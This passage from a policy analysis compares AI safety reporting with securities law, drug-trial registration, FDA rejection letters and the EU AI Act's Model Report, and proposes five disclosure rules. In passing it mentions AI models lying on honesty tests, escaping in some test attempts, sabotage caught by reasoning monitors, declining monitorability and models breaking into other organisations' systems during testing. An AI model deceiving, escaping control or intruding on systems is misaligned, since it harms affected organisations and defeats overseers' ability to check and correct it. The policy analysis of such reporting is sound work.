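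Pao and colleagues recommend that AI companies use "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure it against a formal definition. They also suggest checking for words such as "all" and "fully", and note that courts often treat general statements about safety as mere promotion. This is sensible advice to a client, but readers would learn less if every developer followed it. Outsiders could compare xAI's old honesty limit with a result, as they could with "Level 4", but the "overall judgment" that replaced it is much harder to prove wrong.

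However, the ruling protects vague wording less than this suggests. The legal claims over the phrase "fully driverless" failed because GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained what they meant by it, and Cruise had published that remote staff helped its cars. A developer can protect itself the same way, by defining its terms and disclosing the awkward details. That takes more work than choosing a vague word, so a company may not bother unless a rule requires it.

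To challenge Cruise's claim that its cars were "safer than a human driver", the investors calculated that if all drivers crashed as often as Cruise's cars, they would hit more than 27 children a day. Without the equivalent figure for human drivers, the judge could not tell whether Cruise's cars were better or worse. An AI developer's claim that a new model is its safest yet would be similarly hard to contradict if the developer had not published the older models' scores.

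Judge Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives in February 2026. She agreed that they had not made the statements still at issue, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The case against Cruise and its former executives continued, and in mid-2026 the investors asked to sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

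Lawsuits like this are becoming more common in AI. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from 7 in 2023. They expect investors to find more material for such suits in the reports that state AI laws require, because anyone can compare those reports with a company's marketing. But investors have to show that a misleading statement cost them money, usually through a fall in the share price. A person who relied on a misleading safety report but owned no shares could not bring such a claim, and under SB 53 only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

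### The missing standard figure

Reconciliation works for profits because the company in the example did not choose how its $8 million loss was calculated. An independent board writes the accounting standards, every public company has to use them, and outside auditors check the result. AI safety has no comparable figure that every developer must calculate by the same standards. When xAI changed how it scored its honesty test, nobody could require it to publish the score under the original rules, because no developer has to run the test.

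A developer could still reconcile a new measure with its own old one. For example, an older model might have lied on 490 of 1,000 questions, and the developer might report that its new model lied on only 20 under revised marking rules. The developer could mark the new model's answers again under the old rules. If that gave 200 lies, readers would know that better behaviour accounted for 290 of the 470 fewer lies and the new rules for the other 180. The developer would already have the answers, so marking them again would take little work.

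This would not help anyone compare companies that use different tests, and allowing such comparisons is one of the main purposes of standard accounts. A standard safety score would also be harder to keep useful, because safety tests soon go out of date, while a dollar of revenue means much the same from one year to the next. A regulator that chose a standard test would have to keep replacing it, and each replacement would break the comparison with earlier models unless developers ran both versions for a while.

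## Drug trials and the rules on reporting them

Researchers running a drug trial choose what to measure, whereas public companies in the United States must all calculate their profits by the same standards. The researchers have to name their measure at or near the start of the trial, and many must publish the result by a deadline, whether or not it is good. An AI regulator could copy this approach without first agreeing on a standard safety score. Outsiders have also used the public records to count how often published trial reports depart from the original plan, and have found that they often do.

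### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use to win approval, so its files include failed trials that doctors may never hear about. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used those files to identify 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, and looked for a published journal article on each. The counts below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that summarizes their study.

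| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials and thought that 48 of them, or 94 percent, had succeeded. The FDA's reviewers concluded that 51 percent of the 74 trials had succeeded. The published results also made the drugs look 32 percent more effective than the FDA's data did. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, replacing the published results with the FDA's data lowered the estimated effect by 10 percent for fluoxetine (Prozac) but by 41 percent for nefazodone.

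The FDA had approved all 12 drugs, so the missing trials do not show that the drugs were useless. But doctors had reason to think the drugs were better than they were. Doctors could not correct for this by assuming that unreported results were bad, because they did not know which trials existed. The unravelling argument fails for the same reason when readers cannot tell whether a company has a result.

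*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants and traced what happened to the 52 trials that the FDA did not consider positive. The companies left 27 of them unpublished. Ten more were published as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked. A doctor skimming the abstracts of the 77 published trials would have recognized only ten as failures.

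*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared trials of newer antidepressants with trials of older ones and found that reporting bias had diminished but not disappeared.

### Ten outcomes and one lucky result

An outcome is anything a trial measures, such as patients' depression scores after eight weeks. The primary outcome is the one used to judge whether the trial succeeded. Outcome switching means changing outcomes after the trial has begun without telling readers. It can make a useless drug look effective even when every published number is correct.

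Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten independent outcomes. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten outcomes passes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Half of these false alarms would make the drug look harmful. The chance that at least one of the ten outcomes falsely makes it look beneficial is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 percent. Researchers who could pick their primary outcome afterwards could report a success in more than one in five trials of a useless drug, compared with one in forty if they had to name the outcome first. Real outcomes usually overlap, since a patient who sleeps better may also feel less tired, and this lowers the chance, but many trials measure more than ten outcomes, which raises it.

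*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked for outcome switching in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, the team identified the outcomes planned before it began, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not, and then looked for them in the article. All five journals are listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which articles should report every planned outcome and explain any change. The team therefore did not count a change as an error if the article declared it.

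| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
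| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the guidelines, and 13 left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each of the 58. Two journals rejected every letter. One was the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had the best record on primary outcomes. Its editors said they lacked space for every secondary outcome, although the trials in their journal had added nearly three unplanned ones each, on average. They also said that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

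Editors at *Annals* objected more persuasively that planned measures can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, and it applies with more force to AI, where a test can become useless within months. But CONSORT already lets researchers change an outcome as long as they say so and explain why. In the articles, researchers declared only 14 percent of the new outcomes as new.

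Six weeks of five journals is a small sample, and the *British Medical Journal*'s 25 percent is one outcome out of four. The team did not judge why the switching happened or whether it changed a trial's conclusions, but an earlier review they cite found that, in the eight studies that had checked, switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

xAI said that it had modified its honesty test for Grok 4.20 but did not explain how. The CONSORT standard would require it to do both.

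### Favourable wording

Researchers can also report the planned outcome correctly and then write about something else. In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 205 trials published in December 2006 and found 72 that had clearly failed on their primary outcome, according to a summary in *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients*. Of those 72 articles, 49 had what Boutron and colleagues call spin in the abstract, and 44 had it in the main text.

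Spin means language or emphasis that could mislead readers about a result. An article might dwell on an improved secondary outcome, or on one group of patients who did well, and mention the failed primary outcome only in passing. Boutron and colleagues, cited in *“Spin” in wound care research*, allow that spin may come from ignorance or unconscious bias rather than an intent to deceive. Spin has also persisted, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 abstracts of failed trials.

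Boutron and colleagues tested whether the wording affects experts in a 2014 randomized trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*. They took 30 abstracts that presented failed cancer trials favourably and rewrote each one without the spin. They then gave one abstract each to 300 clinicians with research experience, half of whom received an original and half a rewritten version. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the originals rated the treatment's likely benefit at 3.6 on average, compared with 2.9 for readers of the rewritten versions.

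This trial is closer to a specialist reading a system card than the experiments with students were, because its readers knew the field and had run trials themselves. The wording still shifted their judgments, but by only 0.7 points, and both groups remained doubtful about the treatments. The clinicians also had only the abstract, as many busy readers do, so the trial does not show how they would have judged the full article.

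Registration does not seem to prevent spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 78 acupuncture trials that had failed on their primary outcome. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 13 of the 27 abstracts from trials registered in advance, and in 17 of the 26 from unregistered trials. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. Even if registration does reduce spin, about half the researchers who had publicly named their main outcome in advance still played down its failure.

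### Registration, results and advertising

The American government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies had a strong reason to use it fully until a series of scandals. Sim and Detmer (2005) recount in *Beyond Trial Registration* that GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit for $2.5 million in 2004 over the suppression of results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. The same year, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon publish only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. Researchers and companies want to publish in those journals, so they had a strong reason to comply.

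The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials. It is slightly looser than the editors' rule because it gives researchers until 21 days after the first patient enrols to register. They must list the primary and secondary outcomes and when they will measure them. The timing matters because a drug may look good at four weeks but fail at eight. Researchers can edit an entry later, but the registry keeps the old versions, which Goldacre and colleagues used to recover the original plans.

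The act also set a deadline for reporting results, generally one year after the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. Researchers must enter the results in the registry in a standard form, even if a journal rejected their article or they never wrote one. The duty does not cover Phase 1 trials, which are the earliest in people, or small feasibility studies of devices. A detailed regulation in 2016 clarified who had to report and made it possible to impose fines, which can reach $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026).

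A drug company's one-year deadline for reporting trial results runs from the end of data collection, so the company cannot postpone reporting by delaying the product, whereas an AI developer can do so under SB 53.

FDA regulations require drug advertisements to strike a "fair balance" between information about benefits and information about risks. An advertisement that lists every side effect can still break the rule, because the risks must have a prominence and readability "reasonably comparable" to those of the benefits, given factors such as typography, layout, contrast and headlines. A company may not, for example, promise relief in large type and describe liver damage in grey footnotes.

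The FDA made the rule more specific for television and radio in 2023. The main statement of risks must use language consumers can understand. On television it must be spoken and shown as text at the same time, without distracting music or pictures. The agency has since planned further rules on drug advertising, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. The SEC's rule on adjusted profits has a similar aim, but it applies to two versions of one figure, while fair balance applies to good and bad news. The drug rule is therefore closer to what a reader of an AI launch announcement needs. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not easily have described its monitoring of Astra as a safeguard on 1 September 2026 and left the decline in monitorability for the system card.

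### Compliance and enforcement

In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the act, which Congress had passed more than a decade earlier. Researchers had posted results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and on time or late for 64 percent.

The most recent official figure is a little better, but it was counted by a different method, so the two figures cannot establish a trend. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the rules had no results posted. On 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some of them may have tried to comply, because the reminders also went to people whose results had not yet passed the registry's quality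 checks.

The FDA has rarely gone further than a reminder. As of April 2026, it had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to do more, it agreed to publish the preliminary notices but cited its discretion in refusing to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

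The penalty of $10,000 a day is heavy on paper. A company would owe $1 million after 100 days, matching the maximum under SB 53, and $3.65 million after a year. Companies evidently do not expect to pay it. California's Attorney General could, like the FDA, end up with strong powers and few cases, but California has the advantage of watching a handful of large developers instead of thousands of companies and universities.

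The scope of a duty matters as much as its enforcement. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in the American registry in October 2020. Only four were breaking American law as the study's tracking tool then applied it, and no British or European law required the others to post a summary there. The researchers say four was probably a gross underestimate, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also covered trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, but most of the trials with missing results were still breaking no law.

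Of 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, 58 percent had reported results somewhere within two years of completion and 81 percent within five, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Only 64 percent had been registered in advance, so for the rest, readers had no plan from before the trial to compare with the results.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

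If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcomes afterwards, fewer trials should succeed once they have to register. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later.

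The fall is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The trials were all expensive and had the same public funder, so an increase in small or badly run studies cannot explain it. But registration began at about the same time for every trial, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Patients in later trials were already getting better standard treatment, which left a new drug less room to improve on it. Researchers may also have tested their most promising ideas first. Nobody ran a fairer test, which would have required some trials to register while exempting similar trials at the same time.

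Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations for the decline. It was not accounted for by whether a trial compared its treatment with a placebo or another drug, or by whether a company had helped to fund it. That makes registration a more likely cause but does not rule out better standard care. COMPare also found that many researchers switched their outcomes after registering them, so registration does not reliably prevent switching. It may have worked unusually well for the heart trials because they were large and prominent, and a change of primary outcome would have been hard to hide.

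The study shows that if a similar rule works for AI, regulators should expect safety results to look worse, even if the models are no more dangerous. The developers that follow the rule most carefully would look worst.

### Who publishes a rejection

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and often recommends fixes. For decades the agency treated these letters as confidential, and the company decided what to tell the public. Europe's medicines regulator, by contrast, must publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

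Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA had access to both the agency's letters refusing approval and the companies' press releases. In 2015 they compared 61 of the letters with the releases. The letters dated from August 2008 to June 2013, according to Karst and Torrente's *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015). BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18 percent of the letters, and that 21 percent of the releases they did issue matched nothing in the letter. The FDA had given 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14 percent.

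The 14 percent figure makes the companies look worse than they deserve, because the letters averaged 11 reasons each, many of them technical, and no press release would list them all. Two other findings are harder to excuse. When the FDA told a company to run a new trial of the drug's safety or effectiveness, the company did not disclose this about 40 percent of the time. In seven letters, the FDA reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

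Companies disclosed even less when they had more freedom to stay silent. If an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA sends a refuse-to-file letter. Companies had announced only 16 of 103 such letters, and 5 percent of the reasons in them, according to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021).

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing rejection letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Companies objected that the letters contained business secrets. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also decided against publication. He said the real obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner.

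The FDA changed course in July 2025 under a new commissioner, Marty Makary. It first released more than 200 letters about drugs that it had since approved, though Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that most of these were already public. In September the FDA went further. It released 89 letters about drugs that were still under review or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. The FDA removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from the letters, but leaves in the company's name.

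This reduces what a company can gain by leaving bad news out of its press release, since anyone can soon compare the release with the letter. At least one company responded by publishing its letter before the FDA did. In February 2026 Disc Medicine released the letter with the news that the FDA had rejected its drug bitopertin, and its chief executive called the availability of the letters "a new standard", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. One example is weak evidence that press releases have become more candid, and repeating Lurie's comparison would be a much better test.

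The policy has had an unstable year:

- **April 2026.** The law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA for an unnamed drug company. It asked the agency to give companies notice and a chance to respond before it published a letter, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*. The FDA stopped publishing.
- **June.** Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the FDA's own regulations and federal administrative law (RAPS's *Expert*).
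- **July.** The government confirmed the pause, and days later the FDA posted 14 new letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. The agency was also planning a rule to put the policy on firmer legal ground.
- **October.** The agency restated its commitment to openness about its decisions in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026).
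- **November.** The FDA appeared to have paused the releases again, as Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

Makary, the policy's main advocate, had left by July. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that the agency was again under an acting commissioner on 1 December and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term. A disclosure policy that depends on an agency's discretion can evidently stop as quickly as it started. The petition's main request seems reasonable, because a company may spot a trade secret that a reviewer would miss. But each round of notice and reply would delay publication, and until then the company's press release would again be the only account.

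American AI regulators have no equivalent letters to publish, because they do not approve models before release. The closest equivalent is the confidential summary of internal-use risks that large developers send to California. Developers write these summaries themselves, so publishing them would give readers more information but no independent assessment.

### Fast tests and changing models

The CONSORT rule on declaring changes would be the easiest to apply to AI. It does not dictate which test a developer uses, so it would not go out of date, and a developer that changed a test would only have to write a few sentences of explanation. Fair balance would also transfer reasonably well, though somebody would have to decide which risks deserve prominence. For drugs, the FDA decides this by approving an official label that advertisements must be consistent with, but no regulator approves system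 cards.

Registration is harder to copy for AI evaluations. A drug trial has no results before the first patient enrols, so an entry dated earlier proves that nobody chose the outcome measure by looking at the data. An AI developer can privately run a test in an afternoon, see the score, and then register its plan. Any pre-registration scheme needs a way to show that this hasn't happened, such as having developers register the plan before they finish training the model.

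Even a plan made in good faith can become outdated. A heart trial can keep the same primary outcome for five years because what counts as a heart attack stays the same. But OpenAI made a new version of the ExploitBench hacking test only after seeing Astra's perfect score on the old one. Registration is supposed to prevent changes like this, but this one improved the evidence. Banning such changes would have done harm, but a rule requiring OpenAI to report both scores and explain the difference would have worked. OpenAI did roughly that voluntarily.

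A one-year deadline would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI released several new models between March and September 2026, so results that came out a year after a test would usually describe a model that most customers had stopped using. But counting the deadline from the end of the test, as the drug rule does, would be useful. If an AI developer had to report within, say, 60 days of finishing a test, it could no longer hold back a bad result by postponing the release, and it would also have to report on models it used only internally. Some results would be dangerous to publish, so a developer might have to send them to a regulator instead.

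Drug rules are also designed for a product that stays the same. A company that changes a drug's formula generally has to go back to the FDA, whereas an AI developer may update a model several times a year. A plan registered for one version would soon cover a model that was no longer sold. A developer would do better to register the tests and passing scores it intends to use for a whole family of models, then declare any departure when it reports on each version.

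Somebody would still have to compare the reports with the plans. Goldacre and colleagues covered only five journals for six weeks, and described the workload as high. Few companies train frontier models, so a team of the same size could probably check every system card if developers had published their plans.

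## Rules on the content of safety reports

The European Union's code of practice requires much of what SB 53 omits, including test methods, comparisons between versions and random samples of a model's answers. But developers give this material to a regulator, and the public may get only a summary. Neither the code nor the three state laws require developers to publish which tests they planned, so outsiders cannot check a report against the plan.

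### The EU Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that broadly covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act states those duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the part of the code on severe risks.

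Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the act. The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on the Model Report.

| Measure | What the developer must do |
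|---|---|
| 7.1 | Describe the model, its versions and how it differs from the developer's other models, and supply the system prompt |
| 7.2 | Justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed |
| 7.3 | Give all relevant evaluation results with the methods behind them, random samples, and the safeguards and their limits |
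| 7.4 | Attach available reports from outside evaluators, or justify having used none |
| 7.5 | Report changes that affect how risks can be managed, such as reasoning that people find harder to read |
| 7.6 | Update the report when the justification weakens, and generally every six months for its most capable models |
| 7.7 | Give the AI Office the report, almost entirely unredacted, by the time the model goes on the market |

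Measure 7.3 limits framing the most. For each evaluation, the developer must explain the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare scores across model versions and test settings. The hypothetical developer whose model escaped in 3 percent of ten-minute attempts and 15 percent of hour-long ones would have to give the AI Office both figures. If xAI reported a score on "a modified version" of its honesty test, it would have to describe the modification.

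The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the developer from showing only its best examples, but five is a small number. If a model misbehaves in 3 percent of attempts, the chance that five samples include at least one case is

1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 0.14.

The AI Office would need 99 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must provide, without being asked, any attempt that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The five samples are more useful for showing what a test involves, such as whether the tasks were realistic or the marking was generous.

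Measure 7.2 requires the developer to state what would invalidate its argument that a model is safe to release. Suppose a company bases this argument on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and catches 95 percent of planted sabotage. The company might state that the argument would fail if the figure fell below 90 percent. If a later test gave 80 percent, Measure 7.6 would require an updated report, and the company would find it hard to call the decline unimportant.

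The code is also clearer than SB 53 about new versions. Its examples of changes that can require an update include further training, new tools and extra computation when the model answers, which OpenAI's Pro versions use. If a developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment and the update before putting the changed model on the market. The duty depends on whether the change materially undermines the earlier justification, so a developer could argue that a Pro version does not undermine it.

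A developer may submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must immediately provide an interim report with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. This interim report need not include the evaluation results in Measure 7.3, so for up to three weeks the regulator may have the company's argument for releasing the model without most of the evidence. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates the code, came out 16 business days after the release and would have missed the extended deadline.

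The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards. Developers need not publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

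The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer will usually decide first. California's duty to publish is unconditional but requires little detail. A company that follows both sets of rules therefore writes the detailed account that critics want, but may lawfully publish a much vaguer one.

### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission could not enforce these duties in the code's first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before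 2 August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than thirty companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

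The Office has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organizations' systems during testing. It sent them requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Measure 7.5 gives less legible reasoning as an example of what a Model Report should cover, so the Office may be checking whether the companies' reports covered it.

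In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers doubt that the act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research, but that doubt does not apply to the Model Report for a model already on sale.

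According to an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, a weakness that more detailed reporting would not fix. The signatories therefore want the EU to build its own capacity to verify evaluation results. The public cannot help much because it does not see the full reports.

### Three reporting templates

Researchers have designed templates that a regulator could adopt for public reports.

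STREAM is the reporting standard most relevant to severe risks. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote it, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, the performance of a baseline such as human experts, and the interpretation of the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three leading developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports predate STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed without a template but doesn't test whether they would follow one.

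EvalCards is a shorter, general-purpose form. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, ask a developer to list the kinds of input and output it tested, the languages, and each capability and safety evaluation with its benchmark, metric, score and prompting method. The form also has fields for outside risk assessments and for footnotes. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill it in for three models using the developers' public documents:

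- For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found one safety score, an average of 80.6 across six sets of questions.
- For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they found no safety evaluations.
- For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found a description of an internal safety review but no results from it. They could not establish how Google had prompted the model or which metrics it had used for its capability scores.

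OLMo 2's average of 80.6 shows why a template should require separate results for each set. A model that scored 95 on five sets and 8.6 on the sixth would have the same average, and a reader who saw only the average would not know that the model had failed badly on one kind of danger.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. Its framework follows an evaluation through five stages: design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication. An automated system then collects published scores and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that are hard to compare. Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models and about 102,000 results.

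Of the individual scores, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, developers supplied none of these details and outsiders supplied 16.6 percent. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases.

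These figures probably make safety reports look somewhat worse than they are. Many of the benchmarks test ordinary abilities such as mathematics, and a developer may have published a missing detail somewhere the automated system did not search. But the disagreement between organizations matters more than the missing details, because it suggests the undisclosed settings often change the result.

Demand from users does not seem to improve disclosure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields in their documentation. Many had documentation that warned of possible harm without saying how anyone had tested for it. A model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the amount of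 safety-related language in its documentation. Counting keywords is a crude measure of quality, but the result gives no sign of the effect that the unravelling argument predicts, which is that companies must disclose more to attract users.

All three templates improve how developers describe the tests they report, but they are much weaker at revealing tests that developers ran and left out. A rule against this selective reporting has to take effect before the results exist. Reuel and colleagues include advance registration in their framework, but their system reads only published documents and leaves registration to other systems.

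### Five draft rules

Five rules, added to a law like SB 53, would cover most of the choices that developers made in the disputes of 2025 and 2026:

1. First access. The report is due before anyone outside the company can use the model for their own purposes, whatever the developer calls the release. It lists every version on offer and the results that apply to each.
2. Registration. Before training ends, the developer files a plan with a state agency. The plan lists the tests, the time and effort allowed for elicitation, and one main measure and threshold for each danger. The developer may amend it, but every version stays on file, and the agency publishes them all with the report.
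3. Full results. The report gives the result of every registered test beside its threshold, including tests the developer abandoned.
4. Equal prominence. Wherever the developer publicizes a safety result, it gives the result's main limits in the same place and just as prominently.
5. Changed metrics. A developer that changes how it measures something explains why and shows the old and new scores for the same model side by side.

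The first-access rule would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because members of the public were using the "experimental" model for their own purposes. It would also settle the hypothetical case in which forty business customers get an early version in exchange for feedback. Giving access to contractors whose only job is to test the model would remain exempt.

The rule would have made less difference for the upgraded Deep Think. Google would have had to specify on 12 February which results applied to the model, but it could have named the November evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, as its spokesperson did. But the claim would then have been in a formal report, where the ban on misleading statements would clearly apply. OpenAI would also have had to explain in March that it was relying on the ordinary model's results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

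The first-access rule could do harm in one case, when a developer wants to give hospitals or banks a powerful hacking model for a few weeks so that they can fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Publishing a full report first would delay the defenders and might alert the attackers. A sensible exception would let the developer report confidentially to the agency, with a fixed date for publication.

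Registration is the hardest of the five to enforce. Even if a developer files its plan before training ends, it may already have tested unfinished versions, and those scores may predict the final ones well. An earlier deadline would reduce this problem but make the plan more likely to go out of date. Registration also doesn't stop a developer from setting a lenient threshold. xAI's 50 percent limit on dishonesty was lenient, for example, but it was public, so readers could see that it was lenient and that xAI had missed it.

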